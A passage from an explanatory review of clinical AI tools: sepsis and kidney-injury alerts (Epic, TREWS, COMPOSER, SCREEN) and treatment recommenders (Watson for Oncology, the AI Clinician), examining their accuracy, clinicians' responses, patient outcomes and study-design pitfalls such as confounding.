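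Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the first version's accuracy came from cases like this. They studied 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. In 85% of those with sepsis, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. The researchers then calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores:

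- With all scores up to discharge, the area under the curve was 0.87.
- With only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, it was 0.62, almost the same as in the 2021 validation.
- With only the scores from before clinicians had ordered any of those tests or treatments, it was 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss.

In the last calculation, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients. An alert at that stage gave the doctor no useful information. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in a news release quoted by HealthITAnalytics that some of the data the model used probably reflected the clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis. The model also had fewer results early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop.

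This is a serious problem for oversight because a doctor may take the alert as independent support for her diagnosis even though it partly reflects her own order. The nurse in the UCSF overdose took similar reassurance from the barcode scan.

### Different hospitals and a sudden change in patients

The first version's performance also varied between hospitals. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals from January 2020 to June 2022. According to the University of Michigan, the model did worse in hospitals that had more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more cancer patients. A likely reason is that very ill patients have abnormal vital signs and blood results whether or not they have sepsis, which makes sepsis harder to detect.

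Positive predictive value usually rises as a condition becomes more common, but this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model was worst at recognising sepsis in the hospitals where sepsis was most common, so the rule may not hold here.

Researchers at Northwell Health reviewed outside tests of Epic's prediction tools published up to August 2025. According to TechTarget's account of the review, the Epic Sepsis Model's average area under the curve across studies was 0.65, not much better than Michigan's result.

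The number of alerts can also change after a hospital has chosen its threshold. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts at a threshold of 6, with no more than one alert per patient per day. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. The daily number of alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

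The additional alerts must have come from patients who were sicker than before. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, which removed many of the healthier patients, but that alone would have raised the share of patients with alerts without increasing the number of alerts. The researchers did not check how many of the alerts were correct. Even a correct alert might have been of little use, since many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

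The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The hospital was able to do this within weeks. A hospital that tracks the daily number of alerts could notice the problem sooner, and it needs somebody with the authority to change the threshold or stop the alerts.

### The second version

The second version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. Its inputs include age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, nurses' assessments and medicines. Epic trained it to predict sepsis under the Sepsis-3 clinical definition, which requires signs of infection and worsening organ function. Hospitals can retrain it on data from their own patients.

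Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the model on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency department visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the results.

| | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
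| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts for each case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

This improves on the first version, which had an area under the curve of 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients and, at the same sensitivity, a positive predictive value of 7% to 14%. With the newer version, staff would have to evaluate roughly four to eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis, instead of seven to 14.

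The thresholds show why one hospital should not copy another's settings. If Michigan had adopted Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and the screen would not have shown this.

The 60% figure is also somewhat high. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, and they left out patients who already had sepsis by then. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, so the model warned of about 42% of all cases there (60% of the remaining 70%). It was probably obvious on arrival that many of the excluded patients were ill, so a prediction may not have mattered much for them.

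Dutta and colleagues ran the second version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern US, without showing the scores to clinicians. In 198,494 encounters, the area under the curve was 0.89. But 68% of the patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the area under the curve was only 0.75. The 0.89 therefore overstates the improvement on the 2021 result of 0.63, because the 2021 study covered only hospitalised patients.

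At a threshold of 9, which best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. About one in nine flagged patients had sepsis. No threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50%. Kamran and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that a value of 60% might be a reasonable compromise between alert fatigue and better decisions. The second version is still well short of that.

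The number of sepsis cases still depends heavily on the definition used. Among the same patients, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's definition and 2,366 under the one used for US hospital quality reporting. A hospital that wants to improve its quality scores could find that many alerts judged correct under Sepsis-3 are for patients its official figures do not count as sepsis cases.

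The second version seems to have largely fixed the problem of late alerts. In the four health systems, the area under the curve was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found that the area under the curve for Sepsis-3 did not fall when they counted only scores from before the order for cultures or antibiotics, but fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order.

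However, a patient counts as having sepsis under Sepsis-3 only if somebody ordered a culture and antibiotics. If every clinician missed a case, the researchers would record it as "no sepsis", and a correct alert would count as a false alarm. Such studies therefore cannot measure how well the model finds patients whose sepsis clinicians never recognise.

### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these results count each patient once, but a nurse may get several alerts about the same patient. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports the second version's accuracy both per patient and per prediction. It covers 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals that had not retrained the model, and uses a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

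The area under the curve was 0.86 when counted by patient, and there were six false alerts for every true one. The researchers used each septic patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset, and every other patient's highest score during the whole stay. The calculation therefore left out an alert that came two days before a patient developed sepsis, although a nurse would have had to respond to it.

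They then checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score. The area under the curve fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour period, so 0.62 may be low for a hospital that has retrained the model. The Boston calculation began two hours after admission, when many of the alerts had already appeared. But both studies found that most individual alerts were false, and that the share of false alerts was far higher than the per-patient figures would suggest.

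Hospitals often respond by muting further alerts for several hours after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false. In the Boston data, the same mute lowered the area under the curve to 0.53. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, which then mutes the alert that would have come at the right time. A hospital could avoid this by allowing a new alert during the mute if the score rises much further, though neither study tested that.

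None of these three 2026 studies measured whether patients did better. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests a benefit from Epic's model. In that before-and-after comparison, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower once staff received the alerts. They warn that the study identified sepsis from billing codes. Staff who were paying more attention to sepsis may also have recorded milder cases as sepsis, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts prevented no deaths.

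## Do alerts help patients? Trials in sepsis and kidney injury

Acute kidney injury is a sudden fall in kidney function. It affects about 15% of hospital patients, usually without symptoms, and doctors record it in fewer than half of cases. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial that randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in the north-eastern US to an alert or to usual care.

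### A correct alert with no overall benefit

The software looked for a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. A patient qualified if the level had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or had reached 1.5 times the lowest value of the previous week. This fixed rule detects kidney injury that has already begun rather than predicting it.

In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's record. Clicking "agree" or "disagree" silenced it for that person for 48 hours. The pop-up also offered to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and linked to a set of orders for blood tests, urine tests and kidney imaging. It did not recommend a treatment or identify which of the patient's drugs might be harming the kidneys. In the usual-care group, the software logged the same alerts without showing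 them. The software generated about 38 alerts per patient, including the silent ones.

The alerts were almost always correct, because the rise in creatinine that triggered them is also how doctors define acute kidney injury. Laboratory errors caused only 11 of the 6,030 patients to be misidentified. Staff responded modestly to the alerts. Within a day, they ordered a fluid drip for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group. By the end of the stay, they had recorded the diagnosis for 70% of the alert group and 63% of the usual-care group. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

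Patients in the alert group did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. The confidence interval ran from a 7% lower risk with alerts to a 13% higher risk, which excludes the 20% reduction that the researchers had thought large enough to justify interrupting doctors.

An alert can be judged on its accuracy (how well it picks out the right patients), the response (what staff do differently because of it) and the benefit (how much better patients do as a result). The kidney alert was almost perfectly accurate, but staff changed little in response and patients did not measurably benefit. One likely reason is that kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who learns of it sooner may still not know what to do.

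### More deaths at two hospitals

Across all six hospitals, 8.9% of patients in both groups died within 14 days, but the results at the two non-teaching hospitals were worrying. There, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the usual-care group (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts (7.9%) than without (9.0%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

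There are good reasons to take the extra deaths seriously. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals before they introduced alerts at these two. The death rate in the usual-care group also matched the two hospitals' rate from before the trial, so the difference was not due to unusually few deaths in that group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the risk of death was still 58% higher with alerts.

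However, the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. There are 15 ways to pick two hospitals out of six, and the trial compared four outcomes, so 60 comparisons were possible. If the alert had the same effect everywhere, a gap this large between the two types of hospital would arise by chance about once in 1,000 comparisons. The chance of finding at least one such gap in 60 comparisons is up to about 6%.

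Nobody found a mechanism either, and fluids, drugs, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. Wilson and colleagues speculate that the alert distracted doctors from more important problems or led them to do something unnecessary. They call the result "hypothesis generating", but a result of that kind cannot support their claim that the assumption of minimal risk "proved incorrect".

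Hospitals still have a strong reason to monitor deaths at each site when they introduce an alert. An outside safety board reviewed the trial's data four times but did not analyze the hospitals separately. The ethics boards had also let the trial run without patients' consent because they considered an informational alert very unlikely to affect anyone's welfare.

### Other kidney alerts

Earlier evaluations had mixed results, possibly because of their designs. Wilson and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of 64,512 patients in which mortality fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after hospitals introduced software for kidney injury. That design cannot easily separate the software's effect from other improvements over the same years. Wilson and colleagues also cite a randomised UK trial that introduced alerts in stages and covered 24,059 episodes of kidney injury. Patients in that trial had shorter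 hospital stays, but mortality was no lower.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no association between alerts and lower mortality. With alerts, kidney injury worsened less often, but doctors also used dialysis more often, which could mean better treatment or overtreatment.

*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of 2,208 patients that combined a kidney injury alert with a bundle of recommended care. Doctors diagnosed more kidney injury and treated it more actively, but patients' kidney function and other outcomes were no better.

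A narrower alert may work better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of one for patients with kidney injury who were taking a drug that could make it worse. The trial had more than 5,000 participants, and doctors who saw the alert stopped more of these drugs, according to *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022). Outcomes improved in one subgroup, but this result should be treated with the same caution as the deaths in the earlier trial.

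### TREWS: what a prompt response can prove

An accurate alert has a better chance of helping in sepsis, because antibiotics and fluids work better the earlier a patient gets them. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is a machine-learning model that analyzes patterns in how a patient's data change over time. When it raises an alert, a clinician opens a page in the record, evaluates the patient and confirms or rejects the diagnosis of sepsis.

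Staff used TREWS far more than they use many alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS generated 31,591 alerts at five hospitals over two years. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of them, and for 73% within three hours. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023.

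TREWS flagged 82% of patients with sepsis, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. The clinicians could already see the alert when they made this judgement, so automation bias could have led them to confirm some doubtful cases, and the 38% is not quite a positive predictive value. At one hospital, TREWS alerted only after a sign of organ dysfunction, which delayed some alerts but probably reduced false alarms.

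The best-known evidence of benefit is a 2022 study by Adams and colleagues of more than 590,000 patient encounters. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. The study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians decided which alerts to confirm quickly, and their reasons may be related to the patient's chance of survival. The same article nevertheless takes the difference as evidence that the alert can improve outcomes, and *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls the study a trial that showed reduced mortality.

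A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. An alert fires for 1,000 patients with sepsis and has no effect on any of them. Half have typical symptoms and a 10% risk of dying. The other half have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 400 of the 500 typical cases but only 250 of the confusing ones.

- Of the 650 patients with a prompt confirmation, 40 + 50 = 90 die, or 13.8%.
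- Of the remaining 350 patients, 10 + 50 = 60 die, or 17.1%.

The difference is 3.3 percentage points, the same as in the TREWS study, although the alert prevented no deaths. Researchers can adjust for how ill patients are, but only as far as the record captures it. A slow response may also reflect an understaffed ward, where patients do worse for other reasons. If clinicians instead respond fastest to the patients who look closest to death, the comparison will underestimate the value of acting quickly.

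Every patient in the comparison also had an alert, so even with perfect adjustment it measures, at best, the value of responding quickly to one. To find out whether TREWS itself saves lives, researchers would have to compare its patients with similar patients whose clinicians saw no alert.

### COMPOSER: before and after

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patients with and without an alert, but the two groups came from different periods. They studied COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis, in two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego. When a patient's data differ too much from its training data, COMPOSER labels the case "indeterminate" instead of giving a prediction. Earlier work had found that this cut false alarms by 75%.

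The alert went to the nurse, who decided whether to escalate to a doctor. The average nurse saw fewer than two alerts a month. In more than half of cases, nurses chose the reply that they would notify a doctor immediately, and they closed only about 6% of alerts without replying.

The study included 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the alert and 1,152 from the 145 days after it. In-hospital mortality was 10.3% before and 9.5% after. A statistical model based on the earlier data, adjusted for factors such as season and other illnesses, predicted that mortality would have been 11.4% without the alert. The researchers therefore estimated a reduction of 1.9 percentage points, or 22 deaths in five months.

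Observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that mortality would have risen. The forecast could be right, since patients may have been sicker that winter, but the study had no department without the alert for comparison. The fall in mortality was statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals.

The published figures imply that the number of patients with sepsis also rose, from about 7.2 a day before the alert to 7.9 a day after it, while deaths among them stayed at roughly three every four days. As in the before-and-after study of Epic's model, the death rate may have fallen only because staff identified more mild cases. But patients were about equally ill at the onset of sepsis in both periods, and the number of cases may have risen because of winter or busier departments.

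The evidence on how staff responded is somewhat better. Staff completed all the recommended sepsis treatments for 53.4% of patients, compared with a forecast of 48.4%. Boussina and colleagues also found that patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse replied that she would notify a doctor. For one hypothetical patient, their model estimates 7.7 hours from arrival to antibiotics after that reply, and 14.5 hours after a reply that the nurse suspected no infection. This comparison has the same weakness as the one in the TREWS study, because nurses presumably notified doctors about the patients who most obviously needed antibiotics.

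The study also left out patients who had an alert but no sepsis. Some of them may have received antibiotics they did not need, and that harm should be subtracted from the alerts' benefit.

### SCREEN: switching on alerts ward by ward

The SCREEN trial tested sepsis alerts in five Saudi hospitals between October 2019 and July 2021 (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*). A simple rule triggered the alert when a patient had at least two of three danger signs within 12 hours, based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state.

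The trial used a stepped-wedge design, which introduces a change in stages and in random order. According to the *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial*, all 45 wards began with a silent alert. The plan was to make the alert visible in five more wards every two months until every ward had it. Researchers can compare wards with and without visible alerts in the same period, and compare each ward before and after its alert became visible.

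Critical Care Reviews reports results for 60,055 patients. Within 90 days, 3.2% of patients on wards with visible alerts had died in hospital, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent alerts. After adjustment for differences between wards and periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts (confidence interval 7% to 23%).

The whole benefit therefore comes from the adjustment. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, because most patients with silent alerts came from the early part of the trial and most with visible alerts came from the later part, when COVID-19 was more common. On admission, 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% on wards with silent alerts. More of the patients with visible alerts also had weakened immune systems. An equal death rate in a sicker group could well mean that the alert helped, but the estimated benefit depends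 on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic.

Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* calls the benefit minuscule and says 1,000 patients must be screened to prevent one death. That figure makes little sense because it comes from the unadjusted difference, which slightly favoured the silent alerts. The adjusted result implies one death prevented for every 206 patients screened, which would be excellent for a pop-up message. The article's better objection is that the trial counted only deaths in hospital, so a patient who went home and died a week later counted as a survivor.

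A rough calculation also suggests that the adjusted benefit may be too large. One death prevented per 206 patients would mean about 143 lives saved among the 29,442 patients on wards with visible alerts. Alerts fired for 4,299 of these patients. Staff ordered fluids within 12 hours for 14.4% of them, compared with 6.8% of patients with silent alerts, or about 330 extra patients. They gave new antibiotics to 80.8%, compared with 72.2%, or about 370 extra patients. The alert would have had to save one life for every two or three extra patients treated, which is hard to believe unless staff also helped in ways not counted here, such as giving the same antibiotics earlier.

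Several harms were more common with visible alerts after the same kind of adjustment:

- The odds of starting dialysis or a similar kidney treatment were 20% higher.
- The odds of a new infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use, were 30% higher.
- The odds of a "code blue", the emergency call for a cardiac arrest, were 24% higher.

These results deserve to be taken seriously if the adjusted fall in deaths does, since both come from the same trial and similar models. They also fit the idea that the alert led to more treatment, some of it unnecessary. The code-blue result is less certain, and *Electronic Sepsis Screening and Mortality* notes that it may not reflect a real rise in cardiac arrests. But fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure, and fewer acquired bacteria resistant to several antibiotics.

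The alert fired for about one patient in seven. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the hospitals expected both the nurse and the doctor to acknowledge it and document what they did. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of these patients and doctors for 72%. Calls to the rapid-response team and admissions to intensive care did not clearly increase, so the extra work seems to have fallen mainly on ward staff.

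### Smaller sepsis trials

*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial of a machine-learning alert at a single centre in Thailand. With the alert, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care, which is good evidence that clinicians responded to it. Only three of the 11 studies in the review looked beyond accuracy, namely this trial and the COMPOSER and TREWS studies. The review reports better patient outcomes in two of the three. COMPOSER and TREWS both reported lower mortality, so the Thai trial, the only randomised one, was apparently the one without a clear benefit for patients.

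Boussina and colleagues mention two small randomised studies with better results. In one, with 142 patients, a machine-learning alert for severe sepsis reduced deaths and shortened hospital stays. In the other, at a single centre, patients with the Epic Sepsis Model alert spent more days alive and out of hospital. The Epic result matters because the evidence on the model's accuracy is mixed. But a single centre may have unusually committed staff, and small studies that find a benefit tend to overestimate it.

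### Which designs can show a benefit

Research on clinical AI seldom measures patient outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians and other health staff working with AI. Most concerned diagnosis and usually measured accuracy. Only 26 concerned treatment decisions, and four of those judged the AI by patient outcomes, such as asthma attacks or deaths from sepsis.

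About 86% of the 140 studies reported positive findings, but a positive finding could mean that users liked the software or worked faster. Fifty-four of the studies did not compare people working with AI to people working without it. Strong and colleagues warn against treating the 86% as a measure of how well people and AI work together. The kidney alert would have counted as a success if Wilson and colleagues had measured only whether doctors recorded the diagnosis more often.

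Accuracy, response and benefit call for different studies.

| Question | A design that can answer it | Why easier designs can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Run the alert silently on current patients and compare it with their later diagnoses | Staff who see an alert may change the treatment or the diagnosis |
| Response | Randomly assign patients or wards to a visible or a silent alert, then compare tests and treatments | A log of clicks does not reveal what staff would have done without the alert |
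| Benefit | Use the same random assignment, then compare deaths and complications in everyone, including patients with false alarms | Patients from another period, or with a slower response, may differ in other ways |

Randomising individual patients makes the two groups very similar, but the same doctors treat both. Seeing alerts for one group may lead them to look for the condition in everyone, which would hide part of the benefit. Wilson and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. Randomising whole wards reduces the problem, but differences between wards are then more likely to distort the result, as are changes over time in a stepped-wedge trial.

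Both kinds of trial need many patients. Wilson and colleagues calculated that they needed about 5,000 for a 90% chance of detecting a one-fifth reduction in an outcome that affects a quarter of patients. Deaths on an ordinary ward are much rarer, so a trial of whether alerts prevent them needs tens of thousands of patients. Such trials are less expensive when software handles most of the tasks involved in running them. In the kidney trial, the health record software identified the patients, assigned them at random and logged the silent alerts. A hospital group that already plans to introduce an alert in stages can also choose the order of the wards at random, as the Saudi hospitals did, and keep the alert silent on the wards still waiting.

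## Treatment recommenders: Watson for Oncology and the AI Clinician

A sepsis alert identifies a patient who may need help and leaves the treatment to the doctor. A treatment recommender also proposes the treatment, so its mistakes can lead more directly to a wrong drug or dose. IBM trained Watson for Oncology largely on specialists' opinions about how to treat cancer. Researchers at Imperial College London used the records of past patients to train the AI Clinician, which recommends treatment for sepsis.

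### How Watson for Oncology ranked treatments

An oncologist entered details of the patient and the cancer, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*). Watson also supplied supporting medical literature, according to *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*. The oncologist then chose and ordered a treatment, which puts Watson at A1 (advisory decision support) on Liu and Liu's scale.

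Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped IBM train Watson for Oncology. In July 2018 the news site STAT reported on internal IBM documents about this training. According to *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds* in Becker's Hospital Review, the documents criticised IBM's engineers and the cancer centre for using just a few hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. The treatment recommendations came from a few specialists rather than from guidelines.

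Expert-made cases can include invented patients with rare cancers that few hospitals have treated, and they keep the software from copying the mistakes in old records. But a few cases cannot cover many combinations of problems. If none of the invented lung cancer patients is also bleeding, for example, the software may never learn that bleeding should rule out certain drugs. It may also learn one hospital's preferences as if they were general medical knowledge.

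### The internal documents and IBM's reply

The documents were slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer at IBM Watson Health, presented in June and July 2017, according to Healthcare Dive. They mention "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", which IBM's own medical specialists and its customers had identified. Their criticism is harder to dismiss than an outsider's. However, calculating an error rate from these examples would require knowing how many recommendations the specialists had checked.

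IBM replied that it had trained Watson to help treat 13 cancers, that 230 hospitals used it and that it had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, according to a statement quoted in Best Practice AI's *IBM Health's Watson for Oncology is criticised*. These figures don't show that Watson's advice was safe. IBM also insisted that the advice relied on real patient data, a claim that Healthcare Dive says was reportedly untrue.

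No patients are publicly known to have been harmed. Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM’s Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, says that none were, while Healthcare Dive, citing STAT, reports only that no patients died because of the advice. Oncologists may have rejected the bad recommendations, but the narrower claim is still safer. A poor choice of chemotherapy can go unnoticed because many patients with advanced cancer get worse even with the best treatment.

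### Agreement with tumour boards

Most published tests compared Watson with a tumour board, a group of specialists who meet to agree on a patient's treatment. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* collects results from several countries.

| Cancer | India | Thailand | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 93% | 76% | 79% |
| Lung | 96% | 91% | 97% |
| Colon | 81% | 89% (colon and rectal) | 89% (stage II only) |

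Agreement also varied within a single hospital. At a Shanghai hospital, Watson agreed with the specialists in 91% of 250 colorectal cancer cases, including 94% of stage II colon cancers but only 72% of stage II rectal cancers (*Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*). In a larger Thai study, agreement on new cases ranged from 63% for ovarian cancer to 95% for colon cancer.

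Some disagreements with Watson came from local conditions more than medical judgement. In Thailand the cause was often regional guidelines, and in China it was mainly economic constraints. A local doctor could recognise such problems at once, which is a good argument for keeping doctors in charge of the decision.

High agreement between Watson and a board is weaker evidence than it looks. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies with 2,463 patients and counted a case as agreement if Watson rated the board's choice either "recommended" or "for consideration". If Watson put three of ten treatments in the first group and four in the second, a board that chose at random would agree with it 70% of the time. The Dutch protocol in *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool* tries to avoid this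 problem by scoring each treatment from −2 to +2 instead of recording a yes or no.

Even perfect agreement between Watson and the board would not show that patients did better, and when the two disagree, this kind of comparison cannot show which was right.

### How the AI Clinician learned doses

Sepsis can lower blood pressure enough to cause organ failure. Doctors give fluids through a drip and, if these are not enough, add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure mainly by narrowing blood vessels. They usually aim for a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries) above 65 mmHg. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that a single target does not suit every patient and that doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

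In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to find better doses with reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns which actions lead to the highest total reward. The software normally learns by trial and error, which would be dangerous for patients, so the researchers used the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital. They trained the model on 80% of them and used the rest to choose the best version.

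The AI Clinician's developers divided each patient's stay into four-hour periods and described each one with 48 variables, such as age, vital signs and laboratory results. A clustering algorithm sorted similar periods into 750 patient states. Fluid and vasopressors each had five dose levels, including zero, which gave 25 possible combinations. The model counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each combination. It received 100 points if the patient survived for 90 days and lost 100 if the patient died.

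A policy is a rule that assigns a dose combination to each state. The value of a state *s* under a policy π is the average reward that patients in that state can expect if doctors follow the policy from then on:

*V*(*s*) = Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) Σₛ′ *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) [*R*(*s*′) + γ*V*(*s*′)]

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy chooses dose combination *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the patient then moves to state *s*′. *R*(*s*′) is the reward for reaching that state, and it is zero until the patient survives or dies. The discount γ was 0.99, so the model gave later outcomes almost as much weight as earlier ones. If every patient either survives or dies at the next step, and 80% survive, the value is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60.

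The software started with a random policy, calculated the value of every state and switched each state to the combination with the highest value. It repeated this until no switch improved the result. The final policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. In a second set of 79,073 admissions to 128 US intensive care units, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, while the policy would have given them 30% of the time.

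### Testing a policy nobody had followed

The researchers could not give these doses to real patients, so they used the same kind of records to estimate what would have happened. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors chose the doses that the policy recommends. On the second set of admissions, the estimated value was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

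If we ignore the discount, these values correspond to mortality of about 8% and 22%. That would be a remarkably large improvement from changing the doses of two familiar treatments. Komorowski and colleagues say that all attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new treatments to reduce sepsis deaths had failed. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how intensive-care clinicians respond to such advice, nevertheless cites a similar estimate that this type of model could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%.

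One reason to doubt the estimate is that it may depend on very few patients. The researchers calculated it by assuming that the policy would choose its recommended dose 99% of the time and divide the remaining 1% among the other 24 combinations. If doctors used two doses equally often, a patient who received the recommended one at a given step counted about 2,400 times as much as a patient who received the other. A typical stay had about 14 steps, so if doctors had a 50% chance of matching the policy at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would receive the recommended dose throughout. In reality, patients with simple, stable illnesses are more likely to do so.

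The researchers also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as the gap widened. This pattern too could arise even if following the recommendations did not improve survival. Patients who need no vasopressor are easy to match and likely to survive, whereas very ill patients receive large and changing doses, which leaves more room for a mismatch.

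### How a bad dose can look good

A hypothetical example shows how the software could learn the wrong dose. Two hundred patients are in the same recorded state, but half are much sicker than the rest. Doctors can see this from the sicker patients' cold, mottled skin, but nobody records it. A high dose of a vasopressor would lower the risk of death from 10% to 5% in the healthier patients and from 50% to 40% in the sicker ones. Doctors give it to 20 of the healthier patients and 80 of the sicker ones.

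| Dose | Healthier patients | Sicker patients | Deaths | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80 (8 die) | 20 (10 die) | 18 of 100 | 64 |
| High | 20 (1 dies) | 80 (32 die) | 33 of 100 | 34 |

The software would choose the low dose because that dose has the higher apparent value. It would predict 36 deaths if all 200 patients received the low dose, but 60 would die. The doctors' choices led to 51 deaths, and giving everyone the high dose would have led to 45. The prediction is wrong because of confounding, which means that something missing from the data influences both the treatment and the outcome. More records of the same kind would not solve the problem.

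Scarce data cause a different error. Suppose that the usual dose in some state has a reliably estimated mortality of 30%, and that ten unusual doses each have a true mortality of 40% but only five past patients. For each unusual dose, the chance that all five patients survived is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one of the ten has a perfect record is better than even. Because the software chooses the dose with the highest estimated value, it would then recommend a dose with a perfect record over the usual dose, even though the usual dose has a lower true mortality.

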